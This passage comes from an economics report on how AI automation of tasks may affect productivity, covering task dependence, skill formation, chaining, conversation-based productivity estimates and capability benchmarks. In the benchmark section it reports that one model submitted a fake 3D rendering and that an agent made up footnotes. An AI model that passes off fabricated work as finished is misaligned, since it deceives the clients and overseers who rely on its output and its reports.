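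Totals for the whole sample point in the opposite direction. In late 2021, marketplaces accounted for 0.66 percent of firms' spending and the two AI companies for close to zero. By the third quarter of 2025, marketplaces accounted for 0.14 percent and the AI companies for 2.85 percent. If all of that AI spending had replaced freelancers, the share spent on this kind of work would have more than quadrupled, and σ would be above 1. Much of it probably paid for other things, such as coding assistants for employees, but the payment records do not show how much.

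## Whether tasks can be automated one at a time

An elasticity between tasks is meaningful only if the tasks are separate, so that a firm can give one to AI and leave the others unchanged. Most task-based models assume this, and so do forecasts that add up savings over a list of tasks. But a list divides work too finely if a firm gains nothing until it hands several tasks to AI together, and too coarsely if AI can do only some of the steps inside one listed task. A cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe, an example from Alex Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, has not made most of a meal.

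### Doing one task makes people better at related ones

Firms usually hire people for jobs made up of many tasks instead of buying each task separately. Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* suggests that this is because doing one task makes a worker more productive at related ones. In an example quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, a programmer spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. If AI takes over the writing, a simple count of tasks implies it saves half of the programmer's time. But people find bugs faster in code they wrote themselves. If debugging the AI's code takes the programmer twice as long, AI saves no time.

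The table extends this example to an eight-hour day with three hours of coding, three of debugging and two of talking to customers, always in the same proportions.

| What AI can do | Output if tasks are independent | If the programmer debugs AI's code at three-quarters speed | If at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1 |
| Coding and debugging | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |

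At half speed, automating coding adds nothing to output, and then automating debugging as well quadruples it. At any lower speed, the programmer would ignore the AI system and keep writing code by hand. This effect is stronger than complementarity between tasks. The tasks in the table are perfect complements, yet AI coding still raises output by 60 percent when they are independent.

Trammell calls a cluster of tasks with strong learning effects a workflow. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow has little or no effect on output, but automating the rest has a larger effect. The gain could be larger still if machines also learn by doing, because an AI system can practice a wider range of tasks than any one person. Automating two jobs would then have more than twice the effect of automating one.

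Jobs with many tasks are only weak evidence for this theory, because firms might also bundle tasks to reduce how often work passes between people. The theory would explain AI's small effects on productivity so far, but so would the simpler idea that AI is not yet very useful.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Trammell sees support for the theory in a randomized experiment with 52 software developers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked them to write two short programs using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

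The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
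|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then left all the coding to AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| No assistant | 26 | about 25 | 67% |

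The AI users who understood their code well took almost as long as people without AI, and those who had AI write everything saved five or six minutes but understood much less. This fits Trammell's theory. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious developers may have asked better questions.

Trammell's model depends on how long people take to debug code that AI wrote, which the experiment did not measure. If debugging speed were proportional to the quiz score, the AI group would debug at about three-quarters of the other group's speed. In the table of the programmer's day, AI coding would then raise output by a third, about halfway between the simple count and no gain. The effect is probably smaller for experienced workers on familiar tasks. Anthropic found in an earlier study that AI cut the time for some tasks by 80 percent, and attributes the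 difference to participants in that study already having the skills they needed.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which people who had used AI did worse once they no longer had it, especially if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who used it to explain concepts. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 11 percent fewer per minute than those who had not, though they may have been weaker to begin with. How much a worker loses by not doing a task seems to depend partly on how the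 worker uses AI, so a single fixed penalty is too simple.

Learning can also link tasks that are years apart. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers acquire skill through the tasks they perform and later become managers. A law firm that gives all its contract review to AI saves money this year, but in ten years it may have fewer lawyers who can judge a difficult contract. An estimate based only on this year's savings leaves out that loss of expertise.

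### Chains of steps with a single check

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study a different connection between tasks, the order in which people do them. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three steps in the middle. If the data scientist checks the data, then the analysis and then the report, AI saves some work on each. If AI instead passes its results from one step to the next, only the report needs checking. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain. Its disadvantage is that a failure at any step ruins the whole chain, and the worker has to run it again:

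expected time for a chain = time for one attempt ÷ (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × …)

One attempt takes the time needed to write the request and check the final result, regardless of the length of the chain. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take five minutes by hand, and asking AI and checking its work takes one minute per attempt. The table shows how much more the worker gets done if firms always choose the cheapest arrangement.

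| AI's success rate on each step | Output if a person checks every step | Output if AI can chain steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 70% | 3.5 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 4.5 times | 17 times |
| 99% | 5 times | 45 times |

As the success rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, output less than doubles if a person checks every step, but it increases sevenfold with chains of steps. The best arrangement is four short chains at 70 percent and a single chain of all ten steps at 90 percent.

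Chains can also lead a firm to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose AI always succeeds at finding the data and drafting the report, but succeeds at building the analysis only four times out of five. Each check takes ten minutes. For the analysis alone, the data scientist would take ten minutes by hand, while using AI would take 12.5 minutes on average. But building the analysis by hand also requires the data scientist to check the data beforehand and the report afterward, for a total of 30 minutes. If AI does all three steps, the data scientist checks only the end result, which takes 12.5 minutes on average, including retries. A forecast that assigns each task to whoever does it faster would wrongly give the analysis to the data scientist.

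Over longer periods, firms can also redesign jobs. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps. The first is short, needs an expert and is hard for AI, while the second is long, needs little skill and is easy for AI. They measure AI quality as the chance of completing a step of standard difficulty. As quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and its labor cost falls gradually from 18 to about 12.5. Above 0.77, it is cheaper to have AI do both steps in sequence and a single, less skilled worker check the result. The cost then drops to about 4 at a quality of 0.9 and to 2 when AI never fails.

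The jumps are probably smaller in practice. The model assumes that checking the result of a long chain of steps takes no more time than checking the last step when AI does only that step. A wrong figure that AI picked up while searching for data could be hard to spot in a finished report, so a careful firm would spend more time checking the report.

### Do people use AI on neighboring tasks?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model. They combined O*NET data on about 18,000 tasks in 872 US occupations with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and Anthropic's records of which tasks people use Claude for. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini arrange each occupation's tasks in the order people would normally do them.

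- **Tasks done with AI should sit next to each other.** Runs of neighboring AI tasks were 1.45 tasks long on average, clearly longer than in 1,000 random reorderings. An average this low also means that most runs were single tasks, so long chains were rare.
- **Occupations whose exposed tasks are scattered should use AI less.** Supervisors of firefighters, sales engineers and history teachers all have 25 tasks, of which 32 percent are exposed, but AI does more of the work where the exposed tasks are clustered. Across all occupations, the result is clear only with a broad definition of exposure that includes tasks for which AI needs additional software. The broad measure of scattering also falls when an occupation simply has more tasks of this kind, so part of the effect may come from the amount of exposure.
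- **A task should be more likely to go to AI if its neighbors do.** When Demirer and colleagues compared similar activities in different occupations, a task was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was. That is a considerable difference, since people used AI for only about 13 percent of all tasks. Tasks two places away made no difference.

The results suggest, but do not show, that AI's output from one task feeds directly into the next. People may use AI on neighboring tasks because those tasks are similar. The task order also came from a language model and may be wrong, although ten other prompts produced the same order for a given pair of tasks about 80 percent of the time. Demirer and colleagues do not claim that the relationships are causal.

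### Dependent tasks can still add up to a CES function

In this model, each firm combines steps in fixed proportions, but Demirer and colleagues show that the economy as a whole can follow a CES function of manual labor, labor that works with AI, and capital. The reasoning is similar to Houthakker's for an economy of small workshops, except that these firms differ in how well the same AI works for them, and those for which it works badly shut down when wages rise.

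Dependence between tasks does not rule out a CES function, but this is only limited support for using one. Demirer and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1 rather than deriving it, then calculate how much firms would have to differ to produce that value. The function also holds only while firms keep their current chains and jobs. When AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains, the function's weights change, and data from before the change contain no sign of it.

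In the ten-step job, a forecaster who had observed AI with success rates of up to 50 percent would see the same gains with or without chains. Extending that pattern to a 90 percent success rate would give 4.5 times the original output instead of 17 times. The two-firm example of accounting and bricklaying has a similar problem with data from a limited range, but its firms never change their methods, while the firms here reorganize.

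### More time for the remaining tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes a kind of dependence between tasks that makes partial automation more valuable. In its model, the quality of a product is the quality of every task multiplied together, as in Kremer's theory of faulty parts. Workers divide a fixed amount of time among their tasks, so when a machine takes over one task, they can spend more time on the others.

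Suppose a consultant spends three hours each on research, analysis and writing for a report. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the quality of the report is the product of the three. If AI does the research equally well, the consultant can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other two tasks, and the report becomes 2.25 times as good (1.5 × 1.5). Counting only the time saved would put the gain at 1.5 times. Using AI would improve the report even if its research were half as good as the consultant's, because 0.5 × 2.25 is more than 1.

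The gain depends on how much the extra time improves the report. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the report would be 1.5 times as good with equally good AI research, but worse than before with AI research half as good.

In this model, automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable, so workers' income can rise until automation is complete or nearly complete. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, exposure indices, which add up the automation risk of individual tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the payoff from automating the others.

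A field experiment with supermarket cashiers supports the idea that people work better with fewer tasks. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, cashiers alternated between their normal job of scanning purchases and collecting payment and one in which they only scanned. They scanned over 10 percent faster when they did not collect payment, and the study found that neither practice nor a different mix of customers explained the difference.

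Gans and Goldfarb's model implies that the first tasks to be automated are worth more than a simple count of tasks would imply, and Trammell's implies that they are worth less. Both can be right about different jobs. A cashier can scan items well without also taking payments, but a programmer debugs code more slowly if they didn't write it. The effect in Trammell's model is therefore likely to matter more in skilled work, where AI is currently most useful.

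### Early and later forecasts

Forecasts that add up tasks one at a time are probably too high for the early years of AI and too low for the later ones. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* interprets Trammell's theory as a reason to expect automation to come later but faster than models like those of Acemoglu or Aghion and Bunel imply. Tyler Cowen of Marginal Revolution also expects a much slower takeoff than the power of AI models would suggest, possibly followed by a sudden one.

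The early error is largest in forecasts based on exposure or on single-task experiments, because neither measures what happens to the rest of the job. It is smaller when a study measures everything a worker produces. For example, the customer service gain that Acemoglu uses is an increase in the number of problems workers solved, so it already includes any slowdown in their other tasks.

The later error is less certain. In the programmer example, counting tasks predicts the right output once AI can do both coding and debugging, and only the timing is wrong. The long-run forecast is too low if it is based on the small early gains, or on savings measured while people still checked every step. It is also too low if machines learn from one job how to do another.

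*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this last possibility, in which data from automated tasks helps automate others. Automation in the model can be fast at first, but the share of tasks left to people then shrinks more and more slowly. For example, if the share were 1 divided by the number of years, it would be 100 percent in year 1, 10 percent in year 10 and 1 percent in year 100. Growth still explodes in the model when the economy can invest in more capital, so slow automation of the last tasks does not by itself rule out very high growth.

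These errors are also likely to be smaller for a whole economy than for a single job, because firms and occupations will reach their thresholds at different times. Software is probably among the first, since coding agents can already write a program, run it and correct mistakes before anyone looks at it. Different kinds of teaching may reach their thresholds at different times. Demirer and colleagues point out that a lecturer does research, makes slides and prepares examples in one block, which AI could do as a chain. They expect AI to have less effect on tutoring until it can run whole sessions by itself, because a tutor's preparation is mixed with constant interaction with the student.

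## Task data that could settle the disagreement

Most forecasts rely on exposure ratings from 2023, wage statistics and values of σ that economists estimated for older machines. AI companies have more direct data in their records of what people ask AI to do. These records give an idea of which tasks AI speeds up and by how much, but not of what workers do with the time they save.

### Productivity gains estimated from conversations

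In November 2025, Anthropic used 100,000 conversations with its Claude models to estimate how much AI could add to US productivity. The method has four steps:

1. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user took with it. The average task would have taken 1.4 hours, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent.
2. Anthropic matched the conversations to tasks in the O*NET database. Claude also estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time. It put programmers at 23 percent for writing and maintaining code, for example.
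3. Anthropic took the logarithm of each speed-up, weighted it by the task's share of US wages and added up the results. Tasks that did not appear in the sample counted as unchanged.
4. It spread the total over ten years, on the assumption that the whole economy would adopt AI in that time and that investment would rise with productivity.

Anthropic estimates that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to TFP growth. Over ten years, the labor productivity gain adds up to roughly 0.18 in natural logarithms. Since the logarithm of a fivefold speed-up is 1.6, this is equivalent to AI making about 11 percent of the country's work, measured by wages, five times as fast. Software developers account for 19 percent of the gain. Anthropic describes the figure as an exercise based on the models of the time, not a prediction.

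The time estimates are the weakest part of the data. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had tracked their hours. From each task's title and description alone, Claude produced estimates that had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is a respectable result, but it only tests estimates of the time people need without AI. Nobody checked the estimates of time with AI, which leave out any work after the chat ends. Claude estimated that users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum plans that would take 4.5 hours without AI, but a teacher would still have to read the plan and adapt it to a class. In controlled experiments, the effect of AI has ranged from cutting the time by 56 percent to making people slower.

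People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, and they presumably avoid the ones it would get wrong. In a later analysis of November 2025 usage, Anthropic (2026) found that when companies sent Claude single requests through its API, the success rate fell to 50 percent for tasks that take people about 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, where users can correct Claude and break up the work, extrapolating the trend puts the 50 percent point at about 19 hours. A controlled test by METR put it at about 2 hours for a Claude model of that period. The same model therefore looks much more capable when users decide what to ask and how to ask it. Applying these users' time savings to every instance of a task in the economy probably overstates the gain.

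### What changes the 1.8 points

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million chats and a million API records, and tested two common objections. The first column of results covers chats and the second covers the API.

| Assumption | Extra growth, chats | Extra growth, API |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 within occupations, as in 2025 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| σ = 1, allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
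| σ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5, allowing for failed tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| σ = 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The API results are more sensitive to σ because companies use the API for a narrower set of tasks. If tasks are complements, large savings on a few of them run into bottlenecks sooner.

The σ in this table works differently from the one in the office worker example at the start of this report. Anthropic's formula takes an average of the speed-ups, weighted by the time workers originally spent on each task, which amounts to assuming that they keep dividing their day as before. When the office worker's drafting becomes ten times faster, the formula gives 1.8 times the output at σ = 0.5. If the worker shifts hours from drafting to meetings, output rises 2.3-fold. If workers could reallocate their time freely, the estimate at σ = 0.5 would be higher than 0.7 to 0.9 points, though still below 1.8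 points.

A different simplification makes the low estimates too high. Anthropic varied σ only between tasks within an occupation and kept it at 1 between occupations. The calculation therefore leaves out bottlenecks between occupations. For example, AI that makes billing clerks much faster does little for a hospital that is short of nurses.

The adjustment for failed tasks also depends on how much time a failure wastes. Anthropic multiplied each time saving by Claude's success rate, which was 67 percent in chats by Claude's own assessment. For a one-hour task that takes 12 minutes with AI, this gives an average of about 20 minutes. But a worker who tries AI first and starts over by hand after noticing a failure spends 12 minutes on every task and another hour on the third that fail, or 32 minutes on average. If all tasks were like this, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7 instead of 1.2.

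The estimate changes most with the treatment of tasks that rarely appear in the data. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of a million, a cutoff it chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5 points. A task that appears in only 15 of a million conversations is not one that AI has sped up across the economy, so 5 is almost certainly too high for the models of 2025. But much of the future gain may come from tasks below the cutoff, and counting them as unchanged is just as arbitrary. Estimates from the same conversations range from 0.6 to 5 points a year, depending on the cutoff, σ and the treatment of failures.

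### How fast the automatable share is growing

All of these estimates hold AI's abilities fixed at their late-2025 level. Those abilities have improved a great deal since, and two series of tests measure how fast.

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects to complete from start to finish. The index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. People compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. By July 2026, the best score was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported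 a score of 41.3 percent for that model, about twice the score of any other model listed.

The share of projects that still needed a person fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent in 13 months, a drop of 40 percent. That is about as fast as research tasks must be automated in models where automation outruns the bottlenecks, and far faster than the historical rate in US business of less than 2 percent a year.

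The rise reflects better test conditions as well as better models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, describes a new setup in which a second AI agent reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. Claude Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, though this was still well below the average project price of $600. AI could not replace the human graders, because automated graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one case, the model had submitted a fake rendering of a 3D design that only someone who opened the design file could detect.

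The index's projects are mostly design, video, audio, data analysis and web development, and clients had already described each one well enough to hand it to a stranger. Most office work does not come with a complete brief, so we cannot estimate the share of all US work that AI can do by multiplying 41.3 percent by Barnett's 34 percent for remote tasks, which gives 14 percent. The index also counts every project equally, whatever its size. Half of the projects take people less than 11.5 hours, but the average is 28.9 hours, so a share of projects can be very different from a share of hours.

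METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached up to 27 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same is true of the newest models, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

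A long time horizon does not imply that AI can do every shorter task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours without knowing the project. Most are related to software. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures on tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to three to eight minutes. AI also does worse on tasks that cannot be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

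Tests on ordinary office work also show the gap. In early 2026, Epoch AI asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to its newsletter, a tedious job that takes a person about two hours. One agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization sets for its employees. These tests are small and cover a single employer, but they are closer to what a forecaster needs than tests on freelance briefs, because the work depends on knowing the organization.

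### Measurements that would separate the views

Learning how tasks combine requires data from firms that already use AI heavily. Better tests of what AI can do would improve the inputs to every forecast, but they would not provide this information. The table lists four measurements and the result each approach predicts.

| Measurement | Labor as one total, with high σ | Savings added up by task | Lasting bottlenecks | Bottlenecks that machines soon remove |
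|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income share of AI capital as AI gets cheaper | Keeps rising | Stays small | Rises only while AI takes over new tasks | Rises fast as AI takes over new tasks |
| Hours spent on a task after AI speeds it up | Rise | No clear prediction | Fall | Fall, then reach zero |
| Share of spending on work left to people | Shrinks | Changes little | Grows | Grows, then shrinks |
| Output of firms that automate nearly all of a process | Grows with the number of AI workers | Rises by the sum of the savings | Jumps, then stalls at the next bottleneck | Jumps and keeps growing |

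**Income share and price of AI.** Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking AI capital's share of income together with its rental price, which is what a firm pays for a given amount of AI work. If AI keeps doing the same tasks, its income relative to labor's changes in proportion to:

(wage ÷ rental price of AI)^(σ−1)

The price of AI services, adjusted for model capability, fell by an estimated 38.5 percent a year between March 2023 and March 2026. If that pace continued and wages held steady, AI's income relative to labor's would fall by 22 percent a year at σ = 0.5 and rise by 28 percent a year at σ = 1.5. A few years of good data would be enough to distinguish between these two values of σ.

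The price data are not yet good enough to settle the disagreement. The estimate that prices fall 38.5 percent a year comes from 19 model releases and has a margin of error from 14 to 56 percent. It also divides prices by a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold each year. If AI's income relative to labor's doubled in a year, a 38.5 percent fall in prices would imply a σ of 2.4, while a 13-fold fall would imply a σ of 1.3.

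New tasks raise the share whatever σ is, as they did for computers, and nearly everyone expects the share to rise in the first years of adoption. It will become more informative once the firms in an industry have settled on a set of tasks for AI and AI's price is still falling.

**Hours after a task is automated.** Data on how workers spend the time they save comes closest to measuring σ directly. The office worker whose drafting became ten times faster would go from spending 50 percent of the day on it to 24 percent at σ = 0.5 or 91 percent at σ = 2. Differences this large would show up even in rough time records. But official statistics count hours by occupation and industry, not by task, which is why Anthropic had to ask Claude how programmers divide their week.

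The best early evidence comes from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's AI agents worked about six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, and human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so they build tools to monitor the agents. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that employees also spend more time in meetings.

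This looks like a σ below 1, since hours moved to work that AI had not sped up. But some of the monitoring is a new task that AI created, and a fast-growing company might hold more meetings anyway. Estimating σ would require the company to publish hours by task from before and after it began using agents.

**Wages and prices for the remaining human work.** Wages in jobs that AI cannot do would rise under almost any assumption, so seeing them rise does little to settle the disagreement. In Barnett's function, suppose AI multiplies remote labor by 1,000 and no displaced workers change jobs. Wages for in-person work rise 2.3-fold at σ = 0.5 and 1.8-fold at σ = 10. The share of all income that goes to in-person workers differs much more, rising from 66 percent to almost 100 percent at σ = 0.5 and falling to 0.4 percent at σ = 10.

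Economists should track total spending on human work as well as its price. Wage statistics by occupation exist for the United States and would show a large shift. Economists would also have to correct for displaced workers who move into the remaining jobs and hold wages down. In Restrepo's model, the price of a bottleneck task rises only until a machine becomes cheaper. A price that climbs for years and then levels off while output keeps growing would support this model over one with lasting bottlenecks.

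If tasks depend on one another, output should jump when AI takes over the last steps of a process. An average across many firms would hide these jumps, so economists could follow single processes, such as handling an insurance claim, and record output each time AI takes over another step.

AI research is one of the few processes where AI use may be far enough along to provide this evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. A METR study of Anthropic suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's AI progress, according to Newsroom America. Bottlenecks would produce a large gain in coding and a much smaller one in research, although more lines of code do not always mean more useful software.

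Outsiders cannot check the figure of two because METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with most of its best evidence redacted. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

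### What researchers ask AI companies to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list numbers that AI companies could measure and, in their view, share without much harm. Most concern AI research, where the feedback loop would start.

| Question | What exists | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do algorithms improve? | Outside estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year | Computing power used to train models since 2024 |
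| How many people do the research? | Total staff, growing two- to threefold a year | Researchers and engineers by seniority |
| How much computing power goes to experiments? | An estimate of 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | Spending by research area over time |
| How much goes to AI agents doing research? | No data | Spending over time |
| How much does a better model help researchers? | Surveys and tests of AI on research problems | A randomized trial, and AI's share of technical advances |
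| How does AI use affect output? | Surveys of executives | Use by task, linked to the output of firms or industries |

Spending shares matter for the same reason as in Hulten's theorem. If AI agents account for 10 percent of research spending, a 1 percent increase in their number raises research effort by about 0.1 percent.

The most important missing number is the share of research spending that goes to AI agents. Existing estimates imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same effect as having 15 to 30 percent more agents. For each point to raise research effort by 15 percent, the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, at least half of all research spending would have to go to agents. If only 10 percent did, each point would raise research effort by just 1.5 to 3 percent. The estimates behind this calculation date from 2023, but knowing each company's share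 would still narrow the disagreement considerably.

Companies could also measure how well AI researchers and computing power substitute for each other by randomly varying how much of each their teams get. Since this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to give useful answers. If a lab spent equally on the two, doubling only one would raise research effort by 33 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 46 percent at σ = 2, and few managers could tell these apart. The survey should instead ask about a tenfold increase in one input, which would raise effort 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5 and 4.3-fold at σ = 2.

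### What productivity statistics show so far

US labor productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since 1947 and by 1.8 percent since 2019, according to Anthropic's November 2025 report. Anthropic's unadjusted estimate would double the recent rate to 3.6 percent, which would stand out within a few years. Adjusted for failed tasks, the estimate implies growth of 2.8 to 3 percent, which the United States last saw around 2000. Acemoglu's forecast of 1 to 1.5 percent more GDP in ten years would add less than 0.2 points a year. The averages since 1947 and since 2019 differ by more than that, so productivity statistics alone could not confirm his forecast.

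The data show rapid progress in software. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that making and using software accounted for about half of recent US labor productivity growth and half of its acceleration since 2017. Software-producing industries make up about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40 percent of the acceleration in TFP growth. Since the acceleration began five years before ChatGPT, generative AI cannot have started it.

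Official statistics may also miss some of AI's effect in other industries because they count cloud payments as ordinary purchases, which lowers the measured output of the firms that pay them. Counting these payments as capital income instead noticeably raises the share of digital capital outside the software industry. International accounting rules from 2025 treat some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as investment by the customer, but they do not cover pay-per-use access, which is how most firms buy AI. No official price index adjusts for improvements in AI models.

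In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. That is about a quarter of Anthropic's unadjusted estimate and at least three times the yearly gain in Acemoglu's GDP forecast.
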